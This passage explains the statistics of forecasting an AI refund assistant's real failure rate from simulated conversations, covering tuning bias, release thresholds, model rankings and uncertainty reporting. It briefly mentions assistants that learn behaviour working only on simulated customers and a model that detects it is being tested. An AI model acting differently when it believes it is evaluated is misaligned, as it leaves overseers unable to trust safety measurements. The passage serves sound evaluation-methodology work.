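Selection can still be worthwhile when the candidates' true failure rates differ. If those rates also have a standard deviation of one point, the chosen candidate is on average 1.1 points better than a typical one, and appears another 1.1 points better than it is. The developer therefore needs other data to estimate its failure rate.

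Tuning one system against the simulator has the same effect, because each revised prompt is another candidate. Training against simulated customers may also teach the assistant behaviour that works only on them.

Part of this problem is addressed in official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on data that they don't use for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation.

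This separation prevents a system from being tuned to particular test items, but new customers from the same simulator still have the simulator's flaws. To measure the overstatement, the developer needs real conversations that were not used for tuning or selection. If the developer has 400 real conversations and reserves a quarter of them, an observed failure rate of 8% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a developer with few real conversations may prefer to reserve more of them for the final estimate.

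### Passing a safety threshold

Suppose the company will release the assistant if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 5%. The true rate is 6%, so the assistant shouldn't pass. The table gives its chance of passing, using the usual one-sided bound of 1.645 standard errors above the estimate.

| Simulated conversations | Simulator's long-run rate is 4% | Simulator's long-run rate is the true 6% |
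|---|---|---|
| 400 | 27% | 1% |
| 1,600 | 63% | Under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0% |

With the optimistic simulator, more testing makes the wrong decision more likely. A pessimistic simulator leads to the opposite error. If it gave a failure rate of 6% for an assistant with a true rate of 4%, the company would delay a release that met its standard, but the bias would not cause an unsafe assistant to pass.

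The direction of the bias can therefore matter more than its size. If the developer has good evidence that the simulator overstates failures, a passing result still holds without a correction. Making the simulated customers more difficult doesn't establish this, because they may be difficult in the wrong way. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in 12 of 20 categories and too high in seven, so a developer can't assume that the bias has the same direction for every kind of failure.

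### Ranking two models

A simulator can be wrong about two models' failure rates and still rank them correctly. Let θ_A and θ_B be the true rates, and b_A and b_B the simulator's biases. With enough runs,

simulated difference = (θ_A − θ_B) + (b_A − b_B).

A shared bias cancels, and the ranking is correct as long as the difference in bias doesn't outweigh the true difference. Suppose each bias has a standard deviation of two points and one model truly fails one point less often than the other. The chance of a correct ranking depends on how strongly the biases are correlated:

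| Correlation between the biases | Standard deviation of their difference (points) | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 87% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | Over 99.9% |

The correlation is probably high for two versions of the same assistant that use the same tools. It may be low if the developer tuned only one of them against the simulator, or if only one detects that it is being tested.

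OpenAI's results show that accuracy also depends on the size of the true difference. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of all but one of the large changes in disallowed content, but of only 8 of the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, hardly better than guessing. The large change it got wrong was in sexual content. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies, while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8.

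The ranking can also depend on the number of attempts per request. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few attempts. The order reversed after about 1,000 attempts per request, and after 10,000, Llama had responded harmfully to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. A developer worried about ordinary users and one worried about persistent attackers could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

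A ranking supports a release decision most directly when the developer already knows the current model's real failure rate and considers it acceptable. Suppose the current assistant fails in 5% of real conversations, and the new one's failure rate is two percentage points lower in simulation. If the difference between the simulator's biases for the two assistants has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the 95% upper bound for the new assistant's real failure rate is 5 − 2 + 1.645 × 0.9, or about 4.5%. The developer has to estimate that standard deviation from earlier releases with known simulated and real failure rates.

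### What a report should state

Current guidance on AI evaluations recommends reporting intervals but offers little on whether they apply to deployment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance excludes interpreting results and testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover forecasting the refund assistant's failure rate.

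In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The second needs a wider interval because it also accounts for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST advises evaluators to state which one they mean and to disclose their assumptions. Neither accuracy figure measures how often a model will fail with real customers, who may ask for things unlike anything in the test.

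NIST has also drafted guidance on running automated benchmarks and reporting the results, and took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

The most useful model for reporting simulator error comes from NIST's general guidance on physical measurement. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty* asks for a list of every component of the uncertainty, including those that the scientist evaluated without statistical methods, and a description of how each was evaluated. For a simulated failure rate of 4%, the refund assistant's list might look like this:

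| Source of error | Standard uncertainty (points) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated conversations | 0.2 | Textbook formula |
| Simulator fitted to finite logs | 0.5 | Refitting on resampled logs |
| Simulated customers unlike real ones | 2.0 | Judgement, based on earlier assistants |
| Combined | 2.1 | Square root of the sum of squares |

The resulting 95% interval runs from about 0% to 8%. A reader who disagrees with the judgement in the third row can replace the 2.0 with another figure.

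Some facts that affect the interval don't fit in such a table, so the developer should also state:

- the target quantity, including which users and what period it covers
- how many candidates and revisions the developer tried in the simulator, and whether the final estimate used separate data
- how often the grader misses failures or reports false ones
- for a failure that never occurred, the number of independent runs and the fact that the rule of three bounds only the simulator's rate
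- the release threshold, and whether the developer set it before seeing the results

OpenAI's recent system cards provide some of this information. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, reports how closely the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates. Williams and colleagues also recommend repeating the measurements after each release and reporting whether the forecasts missed any type of misbehaviour, predicted the right direction and came close to the real rates. Publishing these comparisons would give developers and outside reviewers a record of past errors that they could use to set the margin for the next release.
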